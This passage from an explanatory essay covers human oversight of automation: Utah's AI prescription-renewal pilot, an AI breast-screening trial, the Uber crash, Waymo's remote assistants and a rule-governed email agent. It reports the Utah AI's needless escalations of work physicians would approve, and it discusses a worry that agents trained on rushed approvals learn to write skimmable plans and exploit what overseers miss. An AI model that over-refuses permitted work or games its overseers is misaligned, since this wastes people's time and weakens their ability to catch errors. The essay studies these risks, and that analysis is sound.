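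Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include cancers that the screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This shows that the AI arrangement is not meaningfully worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and was equally good at clearing healthy women in both groups.

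This trial is far stronger evidence than the Polish study because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. But it covered only one AI system in one country's screening programme, and it tested the scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. It also didn't measure what happens to radiologists' skill after ten years of reading with marks on the screen.

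The design is appealing partly because if the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows a cancer, the woman loses her second reader, but the first can still see the cancer. The radiologist may look less carefully at a scan she knows the AI has rated low, but if this happened often, the number of interval cancers should have risen.

### Utah's pilot of automatic prescription renewals

Utah's pilot goes further and aims to let the AI complete most cases alone. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also sells video appointments with doctors. State and federal laws technically don't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

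The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the company and two state agencies signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The AI may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192 entries. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

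The drugs on the list differ greatly in how much harm a wrong renewal could do. The list includes vitamin C, melatonin and standard treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article citing Politico, says the pilot excludes pain management drugs, but the list contains ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

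A renewal goes through these steps.

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks that the names match and queries Surescripts, a network that holds US prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and lab tests.
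4. It applies clinical guidelines, and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, may send it to a physician instead of filling it.

The system escalates when Surescripts shows a different dose or schedule, when information conflicts, when the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or when the patient may be having complications from the drug. The agreement refers to complexity thresholds but doesn't give them. A patient can also ask for a physician at any point. If the system can't verify the patient's identity or read the label, it gives her an email address for technical support instead of escalating.

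Most of these triggers depend on what the patient says. Drug Topics (2026) objects that the system can't take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and weighed the advantages against how little information clinicians elsewhere often have when they renew a prescription. If clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, as Doctronic's proposal says, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the usual practice.

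### How the physicians withdraw

The agreement removes physician review in three stages, which correspond roughly to the three positions a supervisor can hold.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review, apart from escalated cases | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | In the loop |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy | On the loop, with a delay |
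| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Over the loop |

Becker's reports the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, or 2,250 across the nine classes on the list. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, or about 1.3 for each of the list's 192 entries. Common drugs will account for most requests, so the system could start issuing some of the rarer ones before any physician has reviewed a renewal of that drug.

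The first stage is also too small to rule out a low rate of serious errors. If physicians found none in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence (the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases). After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be 0.24%. In stage three, a wrong renewal has at most a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed, and the patient will probably already have the medication by then.

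The agreement lists measures for deciding when the pilot can move to the next stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. For stage three, it adds patient satisfaction and speed. However, the company must report any complaint or harm it learns of, and the state can end the pilot at any time.

The withdrawal plan became the main subject of a dispute in April. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, objected that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the program was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a fair defence of stage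 one but not of stage three, because it relies on the review that the pilot is designed to reduce.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring the system and protects the state from claims arising from the company's work. Injured patients keep any right they have to sue. According to Becker's, the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

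A prescription needs a named prescriber, so a doctor's name appears on renewals that she may never have seen. The state promises not to discipline her for this if she is only named and has no direct contact with the patient. Sterz and colleagues would probably approve of not blaming someone who had neither the knowledge nor the power to prevent the harm. But this means that a familiar safeguard, a doctor's fear of losing her licence, offers little protection in these cases. In a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello of Stanford called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also warned that a vendor may later change an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received.

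### Results so far

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents about three months into the agreement. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where physicians disagreed with the AI as between none and "minor-to-moderate". An outside team found vulnerabilities that a patient could exploit by tricking the system, but the office thought these were unlikely to affect ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

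TechTarget reports that the state released more figures after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations unnecessary.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have recommended renewing 720 and escalated 280. Physicians would have wanted more information about 65 of the 720, and in stage three those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. About 87 of the escalations would have been needless. The state welcomes this overcaution for now, but it takes up physicians' time, and over the years there will be pressure to reduce it.

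The 91% agreement rate is hard to interpret, partly because the physicians judged from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug, both could approve the same mistake. Agreement also measures correctness, defined as what a physician would do, and counts a needless vitamin renewal and a dangerous blood thinner renewal equally. Doctronic's proposal cites a higher figure, a 99.2% match with clinicians' treatment plans, but that comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, a different task.

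How carefully the physicians read the cases matters too. Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, an organisation may be able to automate them safely. Utah's stages follow a similar logic. But physicians who approve renewals without reading them carefully would also produce a high rate of agreement, so the pilot could withdraw its reviewers because they had stopped paying attention.

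### When automation helps and when it hurts

Psychologists compared degrees of automation in experiments long before these systems existed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 such experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less to do. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and knew less about what was going on. These problems were most likely when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information.

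By that standard, the colonoscopy software is on the safer side because it points out a growth and leaves the choice to the doctor, while Utah's system is on the riskier side. Most of the experiments were short laboratory simulations, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact size of the effects. The Polish results also suggest that even software that only analyses information may do harm when people lose access to it.

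The finding doesn't mean that less automation is always better, because failures may be rare. Suppose that more automation improves the outcome by *g* in a routine case, worsens it by *l* in a case where the automation fails, and fails in a share *q* of cases. It is worthwhile as long as

(1 − *q*)*g* > *ql*, which is the same as *q* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

In an invented example, a prompt renewal has a value of 1 and a serious error that no doctor catches has a loss, *l*, of 200. The AI should then renew alone only if it makes such errors in fewer than 1 in 201 cases, or about 0.5%. A perfect record in Utah's first 250 patients couldn't establish this, since the true rate could still be 1.2%, but a perfect record in 1,250 could. For vitamin C, *l* is close to zero, so the AI could renew alone even if it failed fairly often. For a blood thinner, *l* is large. A separate schedule for each class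 of drug could account for this difference, which a single schedule for the whole list ignores.

Nobody has yet measured *g* in Utah. It could be large, since the proposal says that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking her medicine. The value of *l* varies with how well the physicians can still catch an error after years of seeing only the occasional case.

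### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that this ability will decline. Supervising an agent takes attention, knowledge of the task and a running memory of what the agent has done, and they argue that long use of AI weakens all three, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of this is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents, but they add a consequence that 1980s process plants didn't have. A tired supervisor approves plans quickly, and if the developer counts her approvals as successes and trains the next model on them, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that get even less scrutiny. They also worry that an agent could learn which failures people tend to miss. They present this loop as a possibility and don't claim that anyone has observed all of it.

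The evidence for the decline is mixed. Besides the Polish study, Mitchell and colleagues cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and complaints from users, including an anonymous Reddit post. The endoscopists and essay writers were using an assistant, not supervising an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is more relevant to supervision. It describes experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that supervisors take shortcuts, but not that their skills have declined.

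One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They accept that better explanations and logs help, but doubt these will solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface can fix a working day that is too long. They answer the suggestion that well-aligned AI won't need supervision by saying that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences may favour confident, agreeable answers that make people less sceptical.

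### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, which they don't test themselves. Several would be easy to try on the physicians in Utah.

Deliberate friction makes the supervisor think before she approves. A physician could read the patient's answers and record her own decision before seeing the system's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested similar measures in an experiment where 199 people chose ingredients for healthier meals with a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to ask for the AI's suggestion and some had to wait for it. People in these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation. However, they liked the more effective versions least, and the measures mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. Physicians know much more about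 prescriptions than these participants knew about carbohydrates, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

The evidence for rotation and for practice without AI is older but comes from a task closer to supervision. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), participants monitored an automated engine system while doing other tasks. Everyone was poor at noticing its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and after the automation took over again they detected more failures than those who had only watched. This remedy takes little time, and a physician might apply it by handling every tenth renewal from the beginning, without any recommendation. The experiment measured attention over an hour and a half, so it can't show whether such practice preserves a skill for years.

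Another remedy is to plant errors. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage to check whether screeners are still looking. Doctronic could put a few wrong renewals among the real ones in stage one and stop them before they reached a pharmacy. If physicians caught 19 out of 20, their 91% agreement would be strong evidence that the renewals were sound. If they caught only 5, the pilot would have no good grounds for moving to stage two. This is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to rate staff, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They also recommend that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval, which is difficult when the reviewing physicians work for the company that sells the renewals.

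### What the remedies cost

All of this takes time, which the AI was supposed to save. One extra minute on each of 1,000 renewals adds almost 17 hours of physician work in a state that is short of physicians. A more attentive human may still catch less than software does. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while its automated reviewer stopped 89%. Even a remedy that tripled the human rate would raise it to only about 41%.

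Mitchell and colleagues could accept an automated check, because their own list includes such checks for properties that don't require judgement. Many of the problems that the physicians in Utah raised may not require judgement either. If the physicians keep asking for a recent lab result before they renew a certain drug, the company can add a rule so that the software always requires one. That is probably a better use of their knowledge than having them ask each time.

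Mitchell's remedies are easier to justify for cases that don't fit a rule. The extra minute adds little work if a physician spends it only on blood thinners and heart-rhythm drugs, much as MASAI reserved its second radiologist for the scans with the highest risk. Someone also has to decide the 28% of requests that the AI escalates, which are harder than average. Today's physicians learned to judge these partly by handling thousands of routine renewals. If the AI takes over the routine ones, future physicians will need to get that practice some other way.

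## Driverless taxis and the people who assist them remotely

Utah plans for its physicians to stop checking every renewal and deal mainly with the cases the AI passes to them. Driverless-car companies have already made a similar change. At first, safety drivers sat behind the wheel, watched the road and took over when the software failed. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi business, now runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car meets something ambiguous, it can send a question to a person in an office, which may be in Arizona or the Philippines.

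### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators had the car's data and a video of the driver, published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

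| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, plans to steer around her | Looking down |
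| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because she has taken the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

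Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software held off braking for that second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber relied on the driver to handle the emergency, but the car first warned her of it a fifth of a second before impact.

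The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond, enough to prevent the crash. It therefore named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

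### What Uber had removed

Until about five months before the crash, two people worked in each Uber test car, one watching the road and the other taking notes on a laptop. A new tablet made note-taking easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person and could then run more cars. A second person might have spotted the pedestrian, and might also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

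Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands. Uber had not replaced everything the Volvo system did. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on. In the simulations, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

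A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, such checks had caught 18 drivers using their phones, so Uber should have known that the problem was common. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance.

The crash is only partly a case of the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. The NTSB calls the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of a system that seldom fails. But it also calls one of her long glances deliberate, and choosing to stream a show is different from losing focus after half an hour of empty road. We can't tell from the crash how a driver without a phone would have done, but it does show that Uber depended on a task that people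 are known to do badly and hardly checked whether its drivers were doing it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's braking system on. It had also changed its software to keep an object's history and to brake in an emergency without the delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Braking that early is a much better safeguard than a more attentive driver, although a company can easily fix software for a crash it has already studied.

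### Assistants who wait for a question

Waymo's remote assistants don't watch the cars, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). Waymo was one of seven companies that replied to his questions about remote assistance.

1. The car encounters something ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes even though it could go on without help.
2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant certified for that type of question.
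3. The assistant looks at the situation and sends back information or a suggestion, while the car keeps driving or stands in a safe position under its own control.
4. The car's software uses the answer or rejects it. The assistant returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a car in another city.

Waymo says that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves most of them by itself before anyone replies. Some requests are simple checks, such as whether a passenger has left or the car is clean. In others, the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited before following the suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

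Assistants need a view of the scene to answer such questions. Zoox, a competitor of Waymo, shows its assistants what the car's sensors pick up and the car's planned actions. The information Waymo's assistants receive is usually about 150 milliseconds old if they are in the United States and 250 if they are abroad. A delay of 250 milliseconds would matter a great deal for steering, but much less for judging whether a road is closed.

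Waymo's remote assistants can't steer, brake or accelerate. Its closest equivalent to remote driving is a tool for a car stuck beside the shoulder of a fast road, which lets a specially trained member of its US-based response team prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

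The five questions asked of the bookkeeper bring out the difference between the two jobs.

| Question | Uber's safety driver | Waymo's remote assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who supervises? | One person in the driver's seat | Any free, certified member of a pool |
| When? | All the time, with perhaps a few seconds to act | When a car asks |
| What do they see? | The road ahead, if they look at it | The scene around one car, slightly delayed |
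| What can they change? | Steering and brakes | The advice that the car may follow |
| What do they judge? | Risk, especially of a collision | Mainly the correct answer to the car's question |

A remote assistant has an easier job than a safety driver because each request contains a specific question, and she doesn't have to watch an uneventful road. But she can only help with problems that the software has detected. The Uber software misclassified the pedestrian and kept driving. If it had been set up to alert an assistant once it detected an emergency, she would have had 1.2 seconds to respond. Waymo accepts this limitation and leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

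According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car acted on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that a car which can reject advice may still accept bad advice, though not how often this happens. Waymo measures its assistants' performance by correctness and handling time, and takes them off live work immediately after a mistake. A target for handling time could lead assistants to rush, even though the penalty for mistakes encourages care.

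### When no answer comes

A safe stopping state is one in which an agent can wait without the danger growing. For a car, this usually means being parked out of traffic. Engineers in the industry call such a state a "minimal risk condition".

If a Waymo car can't keep a stable connection, it is supposed to pull over somewhere safe. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says it requires a truck to remain safe, for example by leaving the freeway, even if no specialist responds. Zoox's cars can also pull over without help. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can take cars out of service when it has too few people to support them.

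Markey's office objects that these plans assume the car can reach the roadside without the guidance it has just requested. A car that needs help getting past a fallen tree may have nowhere to pull over. Stopping in the lane might protect its passengers, but it leaves everyone behind them to deal with a stopped car.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people control several robots have a simple formula for this. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long an agent runs before it needs attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person then spends on it. While one agent runs unattended, she has time for *NT*/*IT* others, so the number she can supervise is

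*NT*/*IT* + 1.

If each car drives for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, one remote assistant can supervise 30/1 + 1 = 31 cars. If each car drives for 10 minutes between requests, the assistant can supervise 11.

She can handle 31 cars only if she works without a break and the requests arrive exactly one after another. Waiting time makes the realistic number lower. If she needs an extra minute to understand each scene before answering, each request takes two minutes of her time, and the maximum falls to 30/2 + 1 = 16.

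The cars also wait for her. Suppose answers again take one minute on average, but answer times and the times between requests vary at random, as in a standard queueing model. A car then waits about four minutes before she turns to it if she has 31 cars, and about 50 seconds if she has 16. A company that wants quick answers must therefore give her far fewer cars than the formula allows, or have several assistants share the requests, as Waymo does.

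Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 17, 2026, or about 43 cars per assistant. The number of active cars per assistant must be lower, since not every car is on the road at once. The fleet completes 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides per hour for each assistant on duty.

For one person to supervise 43 cars, *NT* must be at least 42 times *IT*. If a request took an assistant 30 seconds, each car would have to drive for at least 21 minutes between requests. Nobody outside Waymo can check this, because the company withheld both its request rate and its ratio of assistants to vehicles as trade secrets. The other six companies also didn't tell Markey how often their assistants help. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen.

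The fleet has grown since February. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October and repeated a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 43 cars per assistant, 20,000 cars would need about 465 assistants on duty. If the cars sent a fifth as many requests for help, fewer than 100 assistants could handle the same average load, though the average does not show how many would be needed on the worst day.

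### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but also to ask a remote assistant for confirmation in some cases. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

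The formula works only if each car's requests are unrelated to the others', so it fails in a power cut, when every car needs help with the same problem at once. On a normal day, one car meets a double-parked van while another meets a road closure, and a shared pool of assistants absorbs the variation in requests.

Suppose that 1,400 cars each ask one question that takes 30 seconds to answer, and that 70 assistants are on duty. If the requests are spread over an hour, each assistant answers 20 and is busy for only ten minutes. If they all arrive at once, the hourly average is the same, but the last cars wait nine and a half minutes, and by then the first ones may have reached another traffic light that is out and asked again. These numbers are invented, since Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received or how many assistants were working that day.

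Waymo emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a hearing in March, SFCTA (2026), reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The two counts can't be combined into a failure rate, because one car could cross ten dark intersections and then stall at the next.

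Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Stopping was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but hundreds of cars stopping in the road caused harm that one car alone would not have.

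Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the larger power cut, it began sending all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and continue training first responders. By March it had added training for the staff of its emergency hotline, which had been slow to answer during the power cut, and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

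The software update deals with the cause of the surge by having cars send fewer requests for help. Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. But the update also removes a check that Waymo once thought worth having. How much this reduces safety depends on how often an assistant's answer changed what a car was about to do, and Waymo declined to give Markey that figure.

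### What carries over to software agents

Software agents can also all need help at the same time. If a company runs 200 invoice agents and its bank redesigns the payment page overnight, all 200 may stop the next morning and ask the bookkeeper what to do. If they run on the same model, they may also misread the page in the same way, so adding agents would give the bookkeeper more questions to answer without adding any independent judgement.

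The bookkeeper shouldn't have to answer the same question 200 times. If the software groups similar requests, she can examine one, check a few others and apply the answer to the rest, much as Waymo sent its whole fleet information about a power cut. A wrong answer would then affect every agent, so she should try it on a few payments first. The company can also copy Zoox by starting fewer new tasks when the queue is long. Limiting new tasks matters more for software because a company can start a thousand agents in seconds, while a robotaxi company has to buy more cars.

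Interaction times are usually longer, though. An assistant can often see at a glance whether a lane is closed, but a programmer may need to read the code before she can answer an agent's question. If an agent works for 45 minutes and she needs 15 to review the result, she can supervise 45/15 + 1 = 4 agents, about as many as Kai, the Anthropic engineer, runs at once. How often an agent should ask is a separate problem, which depends on the value of interrupting the agent as well as on the supervisor's time.

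Software agents differ most from driverless taxis in what happens when they stop. Some can stop more safely than any car. A stopped car can block an ambulance, while an agent that is drafting a report can wait all weekend without endangering anyone. But an agent that is moving customer records to a new database may stop with half the records in each database, while staff keep adding orders to the old one. An agent that has switched off a server for an update does harm for as long as it waits for permission to switch the server back on. Software has no general equivalent of pulling over to the side of the road, so someone has to work out a safe stopping state for each kind of task.

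Databases already let an agent stop safely partway through some tasks. A transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none, and if the agent stops halfway, the records return to their earlier state. This doesn't work for an email or a settled bank transfer, because the agent can't take it back. The agent should therefore ask its questions before the first step it can't undo. If it must pause later, it needs instructions about what to keep running in the meantime, such as the old server until someone has approved the new one.

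## A secretary agent governed by rules set in advance

An agent that has to pause halfway through moving a database can keep the right server running only if someone told it beforehand which one. Baum and colleagues build their account of supervision around such advance instructions. In their example, the leader of a research group has an AI agent handle her professional correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators. It sorts them, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, turns down low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention.

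Suppose the agent handles 40 messages an hour, or 1,600 in a 40-hour week. If the leader took 45 seconds to check each reply before it went out, she would spend 20 hours a week checking and still make every decision herself.

Reviewing the week's messages afterwards takes less time but comes too late to prevent harm. In one of the paper's examples, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as the slot being taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals affect them, and by the time the leader notices the pattern, the students have gone without supervision. In another example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times. Each recipient had a plausible reason to ask for it, but together the copies spread confidential work far more widely than the leader would have allowed, and she can't get them back.

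Judging the risk of each message separately would miss both problems, as it would with small overpayments on a thousand invoices. One refusal makes a student wait a week, but a fourth in a row could make her miss a thesis deadline. Baum and colleagues therefore want the leader to work mainly over the loop, setting out before the agent starts what matters to her and when it must involve her again.

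### Immediate and distant reasons

The philosophical basis for this is the theory of meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that a person can be part of a system, for example by pressing a button when a light goes on, without having the kind of control that makes her responsible for what the system does. Their theory sets two conditions for such control.

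- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people it acts for, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons were different, the system would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

A system can produce good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf photos. A secretary agent could similarly seem to prioritise students while favouring university email addresses, and then turn away a student who writes from a private account. The leader can test for this by changing one thing at a time. If she moves students down her list of priorities and the agent treats the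 same messages as before, it was not tracking that priority.

An agent can also respond to some reasons and miss others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) examines this problem in cars that can drive themselves or be driven. Immediate (proximal) reasons are narrow and close to the action, such as the need to brake now. Distant (distal) reasons are broader and usually come from further back, such as a plan, a value or a duty that goes with a job. A car may brake, merge and give way perfectly and still not follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the secretary agent responds to the immediate reason that Thursday at ten is taken but misses a distant one, the leader's commitment to teaching her students.

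A leader who delegates to a human assistant relies on the assistant to pick up such commitments. The assistant has worked in universities, hears how the leader talks about her students, and can answer if asked why supervision matters. Baum and colleagues think the leader can't rely on any of this with an AI agent, so she has to write the distant reasons down.

Critics of the theory doubt that tracking can show who is responsible. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* explains their objection that a moral reason is a fact that is the same for everyone, so a system that responds to it isn't responding to any particular person. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in the leader's rules apply to her through her roles. Anyone may have a reason to help students, but she has a duty to supervise these particular students. Baum and colleagues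 accept that this reply limits the theory to people with definite jobs.

### A draft agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written document a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the delegation, the limits on what the agent may do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it should escalate. The leader doesn't have to write all of this from scratch, because much of it comes from her existing roles, such as her institution's confidentiality policy. A hypothetical first draft might look like this.

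| Part of the agenda | First draft |
| --- | --- |
| Purposes | Answer routine messages the same day. Keep mornings free for writing, and fill afternoons in the order that requests arrive. |
| Limits | The agent may read her mail and calendar, send replies, and accept or decline meetings. It may send an unpublished manuscript only to its co-authors. |
| Considerations | Interviews are a low priority. Long-standing collaborators deserve a personal answer. |
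| Escalation | Ask her about complaints, money, and any case where two parts of the agenda conflict. |

Three messages arrive on Wednesday.

1. An administrator asks the leader to attend a budget meeting on Thursday at three. The slot is free, so the agent accepts.
2. A physicist who has worked with the group for years asks for an interview, because he now also writes for a magazine. As a journalist he is a low priority, but as a collaborator he should get a personal answer. The agent escalates the request and the leader agrees to talk to him.
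3. A doctoral student asks for half an hour the next morning to discuss a chapter. Mornings are for writing and Thursday afternoon is now full, so the agent declines and suggests a time the following week.

The second message shows why Baum and colleagues want the agenda to contain reasons as well as rules. Under the rule "decline interviews", the agent would have turned the physicist away. If declining is only a default that other considerations can outweigh, the agent can make an exception for him, even though the leader never thought of a collaborator who writes for magazines.

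The third reply follows the agenda exactly, so the agent has no reason to ask. The leader sees the problem only on Friday, when a review of the week shows that the agent declined four of five requests from students and three of fifteen from everyone else.

She would probably have missed this pattern by reading messages at random. In two hours she could read 160 of the 1,600, with only about a 5% chance of seeing at least two of the four refusals. Counting refusals by type of sender makes the pattern obvious. Baum and colleagues require records that people can read in this combined form, and point out that a million justifications are useless if nobody can get through them.

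### Revising the agenda

The leader makes four changes.

- **Purposes:** hold two half-hour slots each week for students until the day before.
- **Limits:** the agent may offer a morning to a student who has a deadline within a week.
- **Considerations:** supervising students comes before meeting new contacts.
- **Escalation:** ask before declining the same student twice in a row.

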